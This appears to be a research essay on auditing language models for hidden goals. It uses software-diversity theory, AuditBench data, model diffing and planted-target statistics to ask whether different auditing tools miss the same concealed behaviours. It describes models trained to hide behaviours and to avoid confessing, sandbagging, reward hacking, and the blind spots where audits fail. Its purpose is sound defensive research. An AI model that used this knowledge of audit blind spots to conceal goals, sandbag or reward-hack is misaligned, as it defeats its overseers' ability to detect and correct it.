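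Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained how programs can fail together even if their programmers never communicate. They let θ(x) be the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on input x. Two independently written programs both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this probability exceeds the square of the average failure rate by the variance of θ. They proved that failures are independent only if θ is the same for essentially every input.

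Two programs can fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example with five possible inputs, where an easy one accounts for 99% of use. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together 0.0034% of the time. They actually fail together 0.37% of the time, 110 times as often, because two hard inputs cause almost all the failures.

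### The difficulty function

*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applies the same idea to searching a single program for faults. For a search method A, the difficulty function θ_A(i) is the chance that one application of A misses fault i. It is the same quantity as m(g) in the earlier sections, with a subscript for the method. Its average over the faults that might be present, E[θ_A], corresponds to m.

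The theory assumes conditional independence and treats each use of a method as a fresh random draw, such as a new set of test inputs or a different inspector.

Suppose A runs twice. Both runs miss fault i with probability θ_A(i)², so they both miss a randomly chosen fault with probability E[θ_A²]. The variance of θ_A is E[θ_A²] − (E[θ_A])², and therefore

P(both runs of A miss) = (E[θ_A])² + Var(θ_A).

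As with m(g) earlier, multiplying the average miss rates is too optimistic unless every fault is equally hard to find.

If the second search uses method B, the two searches miss fault i with probability θ_A(i)·θ_B(i). The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, so

P(A and B both miss) = E[θ_A]·E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if faults that are hard for A to find also tend to be hard for B. It is negative if B tends to find what A misses, in which case the two methods together do better than independent searches with the same miss rates.

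In the earlier example of easy and hard goals, with miss chances of 0.10 and 0.50, two sweeps of one method together miss 13% of goals. If a second method had the same two miss rates but with the easy and hard halves swapped, one sweep of each method would together miss 5%, less than the 9% expected if the methods' misses were independent. With a prior of p = 0.10, one clean sweep of each leaves a 0.55% probability that a hidden goal is present, compared with 1.4% after a clean repeat of the first method.

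Negative covariance is possible in practice, but there is little evidence that it is common. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended Eckhardt and Lee's theory to teams that deliberately use different development methods. It showed that these teams' programs could in principle fail together less often than if their failures were independent. The 2001 review by Littlewood and colleagues reports that Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in the Knight and Leveson data and a negative one in a later experiment with planted errors. The review describes that later experiment as rather contrived.

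### Why equally good methods should share the work

Even with positive covariance, switching methods can be better than repeating one. The square of θ_A − θ_B is never negative, and averaging it over all faults gives

E[θ_A·θ_B] ≤ ½(E[θ_A²] + E[θ_B²]).

The left side is the chance that one search by each method misses the fault both times. The right side averages the chance that two searches by A both miss and the chance that two searches by B both miss. Using one search by each method is therefore never worse than the worse of the two repeats. If the repeats are equally good, so that E[θ_A²] = E[θ_B²], using both methods is better than repeating either one, unless each fault is exactly as hard to find with A as with B. Littlewood and colleagues prove this using the standard Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which gives a slightly tighter limit.

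The condition applies to repeated searches, and equal miss rates in a single search do not guarantee it. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of hidden goal. Method A misses the first kind with probability 0.20 and the second with probability 0.40, while method B always finds the first kind and misses the second with probability 0.60. Both methods miss 30% of goals in one search. But two searches with A miss 10%, one with each method misses 12%, and two with B miss 18%. An auditor who used one of each because the methods looked equally good would miss more goals than one who used A twice.

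With more than two methods, Littlewood and colleagues advise using all of them and spreading the searches as evenly as possible. For five searches and three methods, the sequence AABCC is better than AAABC. This holds only if the methods are interchangeable in every combination, so that AAB, for example, leaves as many faults as AAC or BBC. They think this is unlikely unless someone arranges it, and suggest adjusting the effort put into each method until it is roughly true, for instance by giving testers more time if inspectors find more faults.

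The best combination also depends on how much each fault matters. Littlewood and colleagues repeat their analysis with each fault weighted by how often it makes the program fail. The formulas are the same, but two methods that find faults equally well may not improve the program's reliability equally. An auditor who gives more weight to the most harmful goals could similarly prefer a different pair of methods.

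Finally, the advice assumes one detection is enough. Suppose three methods each find a different third of the possible goals. Together they find every goal if the auditor acts on a single detection, but none if the auditor requires two methods to agree. Running one of them three times finds a third of the goals under either rule. Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for choosing methods when two out of three must succeed, so an auditor who requires agreement to avoid false alarms can't assume variety helps.

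### Checking and testing railway software

Littlewood and colleagues illustrated the theory with an experiment on railway signalling software, where engineers look for faults both by reading the code and by testing what it does. Psychologists trained each computer science student in one of these methods and gave the students two simulated signalling programs, each with eight planted faults of kinds that real engineers had made. After exclusions, the results covered 27 code checkers and 36 testers.

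The two groups often missed different faults. In Program 2, 94% of testers but only 15% of checkers missed one fault, while 81% of checkers but only 28% of testers missed another. Littlewood and colleagues used each fault's miss rate to estimate its difficulty, then calculated the share of faults that two searches by different people would both miss.

| Searches | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
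| Two checks | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two tests | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One check and one test | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One check and one test, assuming independence | 19.4% | 21.7% |

A checker paired with a tester did best on both programs, even though checkers found more faults than testers on average. In Program 2 the covariance was −0.038, so the pair did better than it would have if the two methods missed faults independently. In Program 1 the covariance was positive, at 0.004, but the pair still beat two checkers or two testers. Each program had only eight faults, so the difference between the programs could be due to which faults the researchers planted.

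These figures assume conditional independence because nobody observed pairs of people searching together. Squaring an estimated miss rate also overstates the share that a repeat would leave, but here by less than one percentage point, too little to change the order.

Much of the contrast came from faults involving a rule for labelling train routes. Checkers missed 70% of these faults and 33% of the others, while testers missed 29% of these and 55% of the others. Within each group, the covariance between checkers' and testers' miss rates was almost zero. The average miss rates for the two groups therefore predict that one check and one test would together miss 18.8% of faults across both programs, close to the 18.9% calculated from all 16 faults individually.

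Auditors cannot list every possible hidden goal, but they may be able to estimate miss rates for broad types of goal and use those instead. But type averages hide the differences between goals of the same type, so they make repeats look more effective than they are. In the railway data, type averages gave an estimate that two checks would miss 20.7% of faults, while the fault-by-fault figure was 24.4%.

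### When the second method is weaker

A different method can be worse than a repeat if it is weak on the faults that are present. Littlewood and colleagues used the type averages to predict results for a new program in which half the faults involve the labelling rule. Two tests would miss 19.2% of faults and one use of each method would miss 19.4%, despite the negative covariance. Repeating the test has this small advantage only because the averages ignore differences within each type. Weighting the 16 individual faults in the same proportions gives 23.4% for two tests and 19.5% for one use of each method. But if four in five faults involved the labelling rule, two tests would miss 14.9% and one use of each method 20.2%, so the auditor would do better to repeat the test.

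A different method beats a repeat when it would miss fewer of the faults that the first search missed. In Program 2, a second checker would miss 58% of the faults that the first checker had missed, while a tester would miss 41% of them. The tester is the better choice even though testers missed more faults overall, 49% compared with 44% for checkers.

A weak method can therefore be a good choice for a second sweep. In the earlier example with a shared blind spot of c = 0.20, the first sweep missed 30% of goals, and a repeat missed 71% of those. A different method that missed 70% of all goals would be a slightly better second sweep if its misses were unrelated to those of the first.

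A second method can be less useful than a repeat if it shares the first method's blind spot. In that example, a clean repeat lowers the probability of a hidden goal from 3.2% to 2.3%, and a clean result from a method that misses 60% of every kind of goal would lower it to 2.0%. The steering sweep considered earlier missed 60% of goals outside the blind spot but shared the blind spot, so it lowered the probability only to 2.8%.

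### Methods that only look different

It is hard to tell from a description of two methods whether they miss the same things. A nuclear reactor might have two shutdown systems with separate software, one measuring temperature and the other pressure. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) argue in *Design Diversity* that even these systems' failures are probably positively correlated, because some emergencies are likely to be hard for the designers of both. They still consider such variety a good way to improve reliability, but not a reason to assume the failures are independent.

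*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents as the programmers, with similar results. Five agent systems produced 48 acceptable programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs sometimes failed, and 81 of these pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

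Many programs calculated the circle that passes through three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that encloses them. This misunderstanding of geometry was the most common mistake, and changing the programming language did not correct it. Majority votes among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve language models solve 224 programming problems and measured how varying the model, programming language and prompt style affected majority voting. Varying the model helped most. Groups of three programs from the same model achieved 27% of the benefit that majority voting would give if failures were independent, while groups from different models achieved 44%. Varying the programming language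 raised the figure from 37% to 44%, and varying the prompt style raised it only from 41% to 44%.

Programs failed together more consistently on extreme inputs, such as those of the maximum permitted size. Even when they failed on different inputs, the cause was often the same. For one problem, 34 faulty programs had 16 patterns of failure, but most of the programs relied on overall quantities such as the size of a grid when the answer depended on its layout. Nogueira and colleagues also found that the most reliable pair of models (97%) was no more reliable than the better model alone (98%).

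These experiments measured program failures, partly under majority voting, so their percentages don't apply to searches for hidden goals. But they show that how different two methods look is a poor substitute for measuring how often they miss the same things. For example, linear probes and sparse autoencoders look different, but both assume that models represent features linearly.

### What a second method does to the blind spot

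A second method raises the ceiling on confidence only if it can detect some of the goals in the first method's blind spot. With both methods in use, c becomes the share of possible goals that neither can ever detect. If the first method's blind spot contains 20% of possible goals and the second method can detect three quarters of those, c falls from 0.20 to 0.05. With p = 0.10, clean sweeps can then justify a probability of a hidden goal no lower than 0.55%, compared with 2.2% for the first method alone.

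Negative covariance does not remove the ceiling on confidence that a hidden goal is absent. Suppose both methods always miss the same 2% of hidden goals. Of the rest, method A always finds one half and misses each goal in the other half with probability 0.60, and method B does the reverse. Each method misses 31.4% of goals, but one sweep with each misses only the shared 2%, compared with 9.9% if their misses were independent. If the prior probability of a hidden goal is p = 0.10, two clean sweeps, one with each method, lower it to 0.22%. A second pair of clean sweeps leaves it at 0.22%, whereas four independent sweeps with the same 31.4% miss rate would have lowered it to 0.11%.

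## Do different auditing tools miss the same hidden behaviours?

The railway experiment recorded how often checking and testing missed each fault, which made it possible to compare the two methods. AuditBench is the nearest equivalent for hidden behaviours in language models. Sheshadri and colleagues gave one automated auditor different tools and had it examine the same models with each. The auditor missed some behaviours with nearly every tool, but others it missed with one tool and found easily with another.

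### One auditor, 13 sets of tools

The team started from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and planted each of the 14 behaviours in two ways. In transcript distillation, the model learns from chats in which an assistant displays the behaviour. In synthetic-document training, it learns from 40,000 invented documents reporting that it has the behaviour.

The team then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shows the model examples of replies that don't reveal its behaviour. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) also shows it confessions as examples of what to avoid, and makes models harder to audit. Combining fourteen behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of preventing confession gave 56 models. All of them still displayed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama model.

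The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it named up to ten suspected behaviours, and the run succeeded if a separate language model judged that one of them matched the planted behaviour. The full design has 16 runs for each model and configuration, or 11,648 in total.

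| Configuration | What the tool does | Success over all models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | No extra tool | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | Writes the start of the model's reply, has the model write the user's message, or has it continue raw text | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri | Supplies 50 conversations that an automated auditing program has already held with the model | 30.9% |
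| Honesty steering | Shows a normal reply beside one steered towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | Has another language model write up to 100 inputs at once | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | The same, for user messages | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | The same, for raw text | 58.0% |

The other four configurations used white-box tools. One steered the model towards replies that begin like confessions, and another used a sparse autoencoder. A third used the logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer directly into predicted words. The last used activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe activations in sentences.

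Every configuration included chat, so an auditor that ignored the extra tool should have done as well as one with chat alone. Honesty steering did much worse because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the auditor spent its time on false leads.

### Where the tools fail together

Success depended heavily on how the model was trained. Averaged over the tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models with SFT, but in 22.2% on transcript-trained models with KTO. The second group was the hardest, and there 9 of the 12 tools did worse than plain chat and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Each tool had 224 runs there, so a gain that small could easily be due to chance.

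Low averages do not show that the tools miss the same behaviours, since each tool could find a different fifth of them. But plain chat reliably finds flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion, which appear in ordinary replies, and every configuration included chat. An auditor who always found those three behaviours and never found the other 11 would succeed in 21% of runs, close to the average for the hardest group. That average is also compatible with every behaviour having a 22.2% chance of detection in each independent run. With a prior of p = 0.10, ten clean runs would lower the probability of a hidden goal only to 8.0% in the first case, but to 0.9% in the second.

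Even the best tool, scaffolded text completion, did poorly on transcript-trained models. It succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with SFT and 82.6% on those with KTO. The two document-trained and two transcript-trained groups are all the same size, so its overall rate of 58.0% implies a rate of only about 31% on transcript-trained models.

This changes the earlier calculation, which used the tool's average miss rate of 42% and gave a probability of about 19 in a million that a hidden goal was present after ten clean sweeps. If the miss rate is 15% for half of the possible goals and 69% for the other half, the probability is about 0.13%, nearly 70 times as high. Differences in miss rate within each half would raise it further.

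### The same prompts and the same reader

Some of these shared failures may come from how the team applied the tools. The sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and the activation oracles all read activations from the same 50 prompts, which are general questions such as "What are you not allowed to say?" All three tools will miss a hidden behaviour that leaves no trace in those activations. The steering vector based on confessions also came from prompts in this set.

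Auditing tools may have failed to help find a behaviour called Contextual Optimism because the prompts didn't trigger it. A model with this behaviour gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. Auditors rarely found it through plain chat, and none of the five white-box tools helped. A general question about secrets is unlikely to make the model represent an Anthropic researcher, so this result doesn't show whether the tools could have detected the behaviour with more suitable prompts.

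General prompts are sometimes enough for white-box tools to reveal a hidden behaviour. In document-trained SFT models that oppose AI regulation, the auditor found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with plain chat, 8 with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with activation oracles. The sparse autoencoder showed active features for AI governance and criticism of government, which led the auditor to ask about AI policy. Questions that ask an AI about itself may be close enough to AI policy to activate these features. The auditor also found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs with scaffolded prefilling and in 15 of 16 with scaffolded text completion, so the white-box tools improved on plain chat here but not on the best black-box tools.

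The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, may also cause shared misses. It interpreted the evidence in every configuration, wrote the inputs for the scaffolded tools and conducted the Petri conversations. It also filtered the sparse autoencoder's output, under instructions to reject features about an assistant's identity or communication style. This could discard evidence of flattery or self-promotion. Plain chat finds those two behaviours anyway, but it might miss a subtler behaviour if the filter had discarded the evidence for it.

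The team also tuned its tools on 12 models that had all received SFT. The settings may therefore suit SFT models better than KTO models, which would make several tools do badly on KTO models at the same time.

Two tools can miss more of the same hidden goals when one auditor reads both outputs. Suppose two tools each independently produce useful evidence for 80% of hidden goals, but the auditor fails to recognise 20% of goals whatever the evidence. Each tool then misses 36% of goals. If the same auditor reads both outputs, both tools miss 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.20² = 23.2% of goals. If two auditors with unrelated weaknesses read one output each, both tools miss 0.36² = 13.0%.

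The goals that the auditor can't recognise form a shared blind spot with c = 0.20, even though the tools have no blind spot in common. With p = 0.10, this gives the same 2.2% floor as before, however many tools the auditor adds. Giving the saved outputs to a different language model might help more than adding another tool, and would probably cost less, but the two models' weaknesses would probably overlap, as those of Kohli's judges did.

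What an auditor elicits can also depend on the context it receives. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found this when it gave Petri auditors different resources, including a codebase, to examine coding agents for harmful compliance, reward hacking and sycophancy. People running audits could therefore vary the briefing as well as the tool and the model that reads the tool's output.

### Where one tool finds what another misses

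Scaffolded user sampling found Contextual Optimism in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained SFT model and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained one. When the model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic. The auditor had not thought to try that context, but after seeing these messages compared how the model treated people from different AI companies and discovered the favouritism.

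Petri and plain chat also missed different behaviours. The table adds Petri's results to the earlier plain-chat counts for Defer-To-Users and for Animal Welfare, in which the model withholds information when users might harm animals.

| Planted behaviour | Plain chat found it | Plain chat missed it | Petri found it | Petri missed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defer-To-Users | 17 of 64 runs | 73.4% | 41 of 64 runs | 35.9% |
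| Animal Welfare | 60 of 64 runs | 6.3% | 37 of 64 runs | 42.2% |

Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that Petri complements plain chat for behaviours that appear more consistently over several turns of conversation. But Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, so some other subjects may never come up.

If these were the only two possible behaviours and equally likely, two runs of plain chat would both miss 27.2% of the time, the average of 0.734² and 0.063². If each tool were run once, both would miss 14.5% of the time, the average of 0.734 × 0.359 and 0.063 × 0.422. Multiplying the tools' average miss rates, as if their misses were independent, gives 15.6%, so the covariance is slightly negative (−0.011).

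With a prior of p = 0.10, the probability of a hidden goal would be 2.9% after two clean runs of plain chat and 1.6% after one clean run of each tool. Most of the improvement comes from not repeating plain chat, whose detection rate differs greatly between the two behaviours. Two Petri runs would both miss 15.4% of the time, which is almost as good as one run of each tool.

The counts also combine four models for each behaviour, one for each combination of training methods. If plain chat always found Defer-To-Users in one model and hardly ever in the other three, repeating it would help less than the combined figure suggests. Depending on how the successes are spread over the four models, the chance that two runs of plain chat both miss is between 27.2% and 36.8%. With one run of each tool, the chance that both miss is between 5.1% and 21.1%. Switching tools is better than repeating plain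 chat in every case, but the covariance between the two tools' misses could be positive or negative.

These two behaviours are atypical. The paper discusses them because the two tools performed so differently on them, and they were also easier to find than the other 12. Each tool succeeded in about 60% of runs on the pair, whereas the overall averages imply success rates of about 31% for plain chat and 26% for Petri on the rest. The negative covariance for the pair is therefore weak evidence about the covariance across all 14.

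In another experiment, the successes of two auditing agents rose and fell together. Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (*Distill to Detect*, 2026) trained small models to have a hidden preference for owls or for the soft drink Fanta. The models showed the preference when asked about animals or drinks, but almost never otherwise. The team also made three copies of each model by transferring its behaviour to the base model it came from, one with a cartridge (a small add-on with limited capacity), one with LoRA and one by retraining the whole model.

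They then tested each version in 30 sessions with Petri, which they had adapted to look for preferences, and 30 with the AuditBench investigator. The table gives the share of sessions in which each agent identified the preference.

| Version | Owls: Petri | Owls: AuditBench investigator | Fanta: Petri | Fanta: AuditBench investigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original biased model | 37% | 13% | 33% | 17% |
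| Cartridge copy | 70% | 30% | 100% | 67% |
| LoRA copy | 10% | 6% | 47% | 20% |
| Fully retrained copy | 17% | 11% | 47% | 40% |

The versions that were hard for Petri were usually hard for the other agent too, and the two agents' miss rates have a correlation of 0.91 across the eight versions. If an auditor ran one session with each agent, both would miss the hidden behaviour 45.5% of the time, compared with 40.9% if their misses were independent. Two Petri sessions would both miss it only 37.5% of the time, so an auditor who had used Petri once would do better to repeat it than to switch to the weaker agent.

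This correlation comes from only two preferences and depends heavily on how visible they were in each version. Leaving out the two cartridge copies reduces it to 0.77. Both agents also work by talking to the model, so the result does not show how a chat agent would combine with a probe.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Model diffing compares a model's weights, activations or outputs before and after further training to find what changed. On AuditBench, its largest gains came on models that were already easier to audit, which suggests it may not escape the limits of other tools.

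*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tested a white-box method called SVD rank truncation, which splits each matrix of weight changes into components and keeps only the strongest. For document-trained models, it substantially improved on earlier methods, but it remained near the baseline for transcript-trained ones. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* gives success rates of 85–98% for document-trained models and 18–38% for transcript-trained ones.

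The post suggests, though it does not verify, that the difference arises because the strongest component usually contains the planted behaviour and the weaker ones contain the training against confession. Keeping only the strongest component would then undo that training. Before the training against confession, document-trained models confessed 59% of the time and transcript-trained models only 10.5%. Removing the concealment therefore achieves little if the model couldn't describe its behaviour in the first place.

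Scaffolded text completion also did best on document-trained models, which had been trained to continue documents describing the behaviour. The group results give a rough estimate of the covariance between the two methods' misses. Taking the midpoint of each range in the post, rank truncation misses 8.5% of behaviours in document-trained models and 72% in transcript-trained ones, while scaffolded text completion misses 15% and 69%. If each method is run once, both would miss the behaviour about 25% of the time, compared with 17% if their misses were independent. By the same calculation, two runs of scaffolded text completion would also both miss it about 25% of the time.

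On these figures, switching to model diffing adds almost nothing, but group averages overstate the value of a repeat, as they did in the railway data. Rank truncation did well on Defer-To-Users, which plain chat usually missed, and badly on behaviours that need a particular context, such as Data Poisoning. The two sets of results also came from different auditors, and the post's plots show versions of Qwen 14B instead of Llama 3.3 70B.

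The post's experiment used a different auditor, OpenAI's GPT-5, to interpret the replies, and transcript-trained models were still hard to audit. So Claude Haiku 4.5's weaknesses can't explain all of the shared misses on those models.

The first diffing study also tested adversarial decoding, a black-box method that amplifies differences between the word predictions of the suspect model and a reference model. It performed as well as rank truncation, a white-box method. Using both white-box and black-box tools therefore doesn't guarantee different results, although equal average performance doesn't prove that the two methods miss the same behaviours.

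Some diffing methods work better than others when the evidence is weak. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods on models whose training mixed the target material with unrelated text. The older method averages the differences in activations and performs worse when unrelated text dilutes the signal. Diff Mining counts which words the trained model consistently favours more than the base model does, including words still too unlikely to appear in its replies. This method found more relevant words at every mixture tested, and an auditing agent did better with its results.

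If a base model already has a hidden goal and further training leaves it unchanged, comparing the trained model with its base model won't reveal the goal, because there is no difference to find. A second method that compares the two models would miss it too, however it measured the change.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) trains a small part of a suspect model to show a particular behaviour and measures how quickly the model learns it. Models that already have the behaviour learn it in fewer steps. The method distinguished model organisms from controls that differed only in the hidden behaviour, and its tests included seven AuditBench models. Because it relies on learning speed, it may succeed where reading activations fails. But the auditor must choose a behaviour to train, so, like a probe, it requires a suitable label.

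### Human auditors and several methods at once

Studies from 2025 provide less detail about which methods fail together. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four human teams found the reward-hacking objective that Marks and colleagues had hidden in a model. The model had learned to exploit 52 biases in the system that scored its training. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* applied rank truncation to this model. Keeping one component revealed none of the biases, and keeping three revealed three, although the auditor could make only ten guesses. So a method tuned to models with one planted behaviour can fail on a model with many.

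Taylor and colleagues studied sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. The auditing team could not identify the sandbagging models with black-box access alone. Kocher and colleagues report that there were two sandbagging models and three harmless decoys, and that the team classified only one of the five correctly. If a model hides an ability in everything it writes, different methods that rely on reading its answers can all fail for the same reason.

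Cywiński and colleagues compared black-box and white-box methods for extracting secrets from models, and they did not use an auditing agent. This helps separate the quality of a tool's output from the skill of the agent using it.

### Is the evidence missing or unused?

An audit can miss a behaviour because the tool's output contains no evidence of it, or because the auditor fails to use the evidence that is there. Sheshadri and colleagues call the second problem the tool-to-agent gap. It calls for a better auditor or a clearer presentation of the evidence, while missing evidence calls for a different tool or different prompts.

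Text completion gives the clearest example of unused evidence. The ordinary and scaffolded versions of the tool extract information in the same way, but an auditor given the ordinary version never used it in two thirds of runs. On behaviours in document-trained models that the scaffolded version reliably exposed, the auditor with the ordinary version succeeded in only about 15% of runs. Repeated audits with the ordinary version would look like a series of failed searches, although in most of them the auditor wouldn't have tried the tool.

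The auditor also misinterpreted evidence that it did see. For a model trained to cheat on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder identified features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and coding instead of checking for answers written to fit the tests. For a model that grows more enthusiastic as a conversation continues, Petri's summaries described the growing enthusiasm directly, but the auditor interpreted it as sycophancy. An auditor can therefore misread both white-box and black-box evidence.

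A tool can also distract the auditor from better approaches. Auditors who read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those with plain chat, and half of the Petri group used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. This may explain why they missed Animal Welfare so often when auditors with plain chat nearly always found it. An auditor who used plain chat before reading the summaries might benefit from both.

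*NLA verbalizations on AuditBench Llama 70B* tried to measure whether a tool's output contains evidence of a hidden behaviour separately from whether a model can use that evidence to identify the behaviour. It applied the tool described earlier that translates activations into sentences, then scored the output in two ways. The guessing score came from a language model that had to guess the behaviour from the output. The evidence score came from a judge who knew the behaviour and decided whether the output pointed towards it. For Reward Wireheading, in which a model writes reward functions that an AI could exploit, the guessing score was 0.00 and the evidence score was 0.34. For Contextual Optimism, the scores were 0.00 and 0.16.

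The output may therefore have contained clues that the guesser missed, including some to a behaviour that none of AuditBench's white-box tools had helped with. But a judge who knows the answer can notice connections that a real auditor would have no reason to make, and the test used only five runs per model. For one way of selecting activations, KTO also reduced the evidence score from 0.177 to 0.082, so in the models trained with KTO some of the evidence was missing as well as harder to use.

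The cartridge experiment provides stronger evidence of a weak signal. With the same auditing method, Petri found the Fanta preference in 33% of sessions with the original model and 100% with the cartridge copy. Talaei and colleagues argue that the cartridge has too little capacity to reproduce every change from training, so it keeps the strong, consistent preference and loses smaller changes that had masked it. The auditor could recognise the preference once the model expressed it more widely.

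An auditor who never raises the relevant subject can miss even a strong behaviour. The LoRA copy showed its preference for Fanta in 70% of replies to direct questions about drinks, but Petri identified it in only 47% of sessions. If the preference never appeared in a conversation, neither a better reader nor another analysis of that conversation would find it.

Auditing tools sometimes miss a hidden behaviour because the attempt to plant it failed. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an agent that found differences between a model organism and its base model, but not the secret behaviour the organism's creators had intended to plant. The authors concluded that the model organism had failed, not the agent. If several tools miss the same target for this reason, counting those misses would overstate how often the tools miss the same hidden behaviours.

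## Can the dependence between misses be measured?

An auditor can count how often several tools miss the same goal only if the goal is known to be there. Search theorists dealt with this problem by planting objects. Kishi and Tatsuno (1981), in *Adaptive Search and Stop with Uncertain Sensor Capability*, considered a searcher who doesn't know whether an object is in the area or how powerful the sensor is. Before searching, the searcher scatters dummies that give the same signal as the object. If the sensor finds most of the dummies but not the object, the object is probably absent. If it finds few dummies, the sensor is probably weak, and the failed search is poor evidence that the object is absent.

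### What dummies add to a failed search

As before, a sensor of power a that searches for a time t misses an object that is present with probability exp(−at). The searcher scatters d dummies and puts each one back at a random place after finding it. The number of finds, x, then follows a Poisson distribution with an average of dat. Let p be the prior probability that the object exists. If the search finds x dummies but not the object, Bayes' rule gives

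P(object present | x dummies found, object not found) = pM / (pM + 1 − p).

Here M is the chance of missing the object, averaged over the sensor powers that remain plausible after x finds. If F is the prior distribution of a, then

M = ∫ e^(−at)·aˣ·e^(−dat) dF(a) / ∫ aˣ·e^(−dat) dF(a).

For a gamma distribution with shape r and rate s, this simplifies to

M = ((s + dt)/(s + dt + t))^(r + x).

With no dummies, this is the earlier formula for a sensor of unknown power. The table adds five dummies to the three sweeps in that example (r = 1 and s = 3/7), with p = 0.10. The searcher would expect about 35 finds.

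| Dummy finds in three sweeps | Chance of missing the object (M) | Probability that the object is present |
|---|---|---|
| No dummies used | 0.125 | 1.4% |
| 0 | 0.84 | 8.5% |
| 10 | 0.14 | 1.5% |
| 20 | 0.024 | 0.27% |
| 35 | 0.0017 | 0.019% |

The search for the object failed in the same way in every row. Tatsuno and Kisi, the same pair under a different spelling, point out that Richardson and Belkin judged the sensor only by this failure. Dummies provide separate evidence about the sensor, and here they change the final probability by a factor of more than 400.

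Planted targets can do the same for an audit, but two of the model's assumptions are harder to satisfy. The dummies must resemble the real object, and a single number must describe the sensor's power against all of them. Some hidden goals are harder to find than others, so a tool that finds one planted target may be unable to find another. An auditor therefore has to estimate the average miss rate, how difficulty varies, and how large the blind spot is.

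### A procedure for planted targets

An auditor with a suite of planted targets could proceed as follows.

1. Run every tool several times on every target, using the prompts, thresholds and reader planned for the real audit. Include models with no planted target.
2. Record which runs missed each target, and count how many targets each combination of tools missed together.
3. Fit a model with a blind-spot share c and a distribution of difficulty for the other targets, such as a beta distribution.
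4. Average the chance that the whole audit misses over all the values of c and difficulty that remain plausible, then use that average in Bayes' rule.

The models with no planted target show how often an apparent detection is a lucky guess. In AuditBench, the 13 tool configurations give 208 runs per model. If lucky guesses occurred in 1% of runs, a target that no tool could detect would have an 88% chance of at least one apparent detection. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, estimated this kind of noise by scoring the output for one planted behaviour as if it came from another.

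Suppose an auditor runs a probe and a chat-based tool once each on 40 independent targets, with these results.

| | Chat tool found it | Chat tool missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Probe found it | 24 | 4 |
| Probe missed it | 4 | 8 |

Each tool missed 12 targets, or 30%. If the misses were independent, the tools would have about 3.6 misses in common on average. An overlap of eight or more would then occur by chance only about twice in a thousand such tests, so 40 targets are enough to show that the misses are dependent.

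This test is too small to measure the dependence precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the chance that both tools miss runs from 9% to 36%. With a prior of p = 0.10, the probability of a hidden goal after two clean sweeps of an ordinary model would be between 1.0% and 3.8%. The auditor can get a single figure by averaging over the plausible miss rates. If every rate seemed equally likely before the test, the average after it is 21%, which gives a 2.3% probability of a hidden goal.

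The auditor can sometimes skip the statistical model in step 3. If the real audit will use ten particular sweeps, the auditor can run the same ten on each planted target and count the targets that escape all of them. That count includes misses that coincide because of the prompts, the reader or the way the audited model stores the concept. The auditor needs the statistical model only to predict the result of a longer audit or an untried combination of tools.

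### How much a finite suite can prove

Suppose at least one tool catches every target, with no lucky guesses. The best single estimate of c is then zero, which would remove the ceiling on confidence altogether. But a small suite could easily contain no target from the blind spot by chance. If a share c of possible goals lies in the blind spot, N independent targets all fall outside it with probability (1 − c)ᴺ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound:

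c ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/N).

If c were any larger, a perfect score would occur less than 5% of the time. The same bound applies to the chance that the whole audit misses a goal, so it covers both goals in the blind spot and goals that are merely hard to find.

The table shows this bound and the average value of c for an auditor who initially thought every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The last two columns give the probability of a hidden goal after a long run of clean sweeps, with p = 0.10.

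| Independent targets, all caught | Average c | Upper bound on c | Goal present, using the average | Goal present, using the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16.7% | 52.7% | 1.8% | 5.5% |
| 14 | 6.3% | 19.3% | 0.69% | 2.1% |
| 56 | 1.7% | 5.2% | 0.19% | 0.6% |
| 332 | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.03% | 0.1% |

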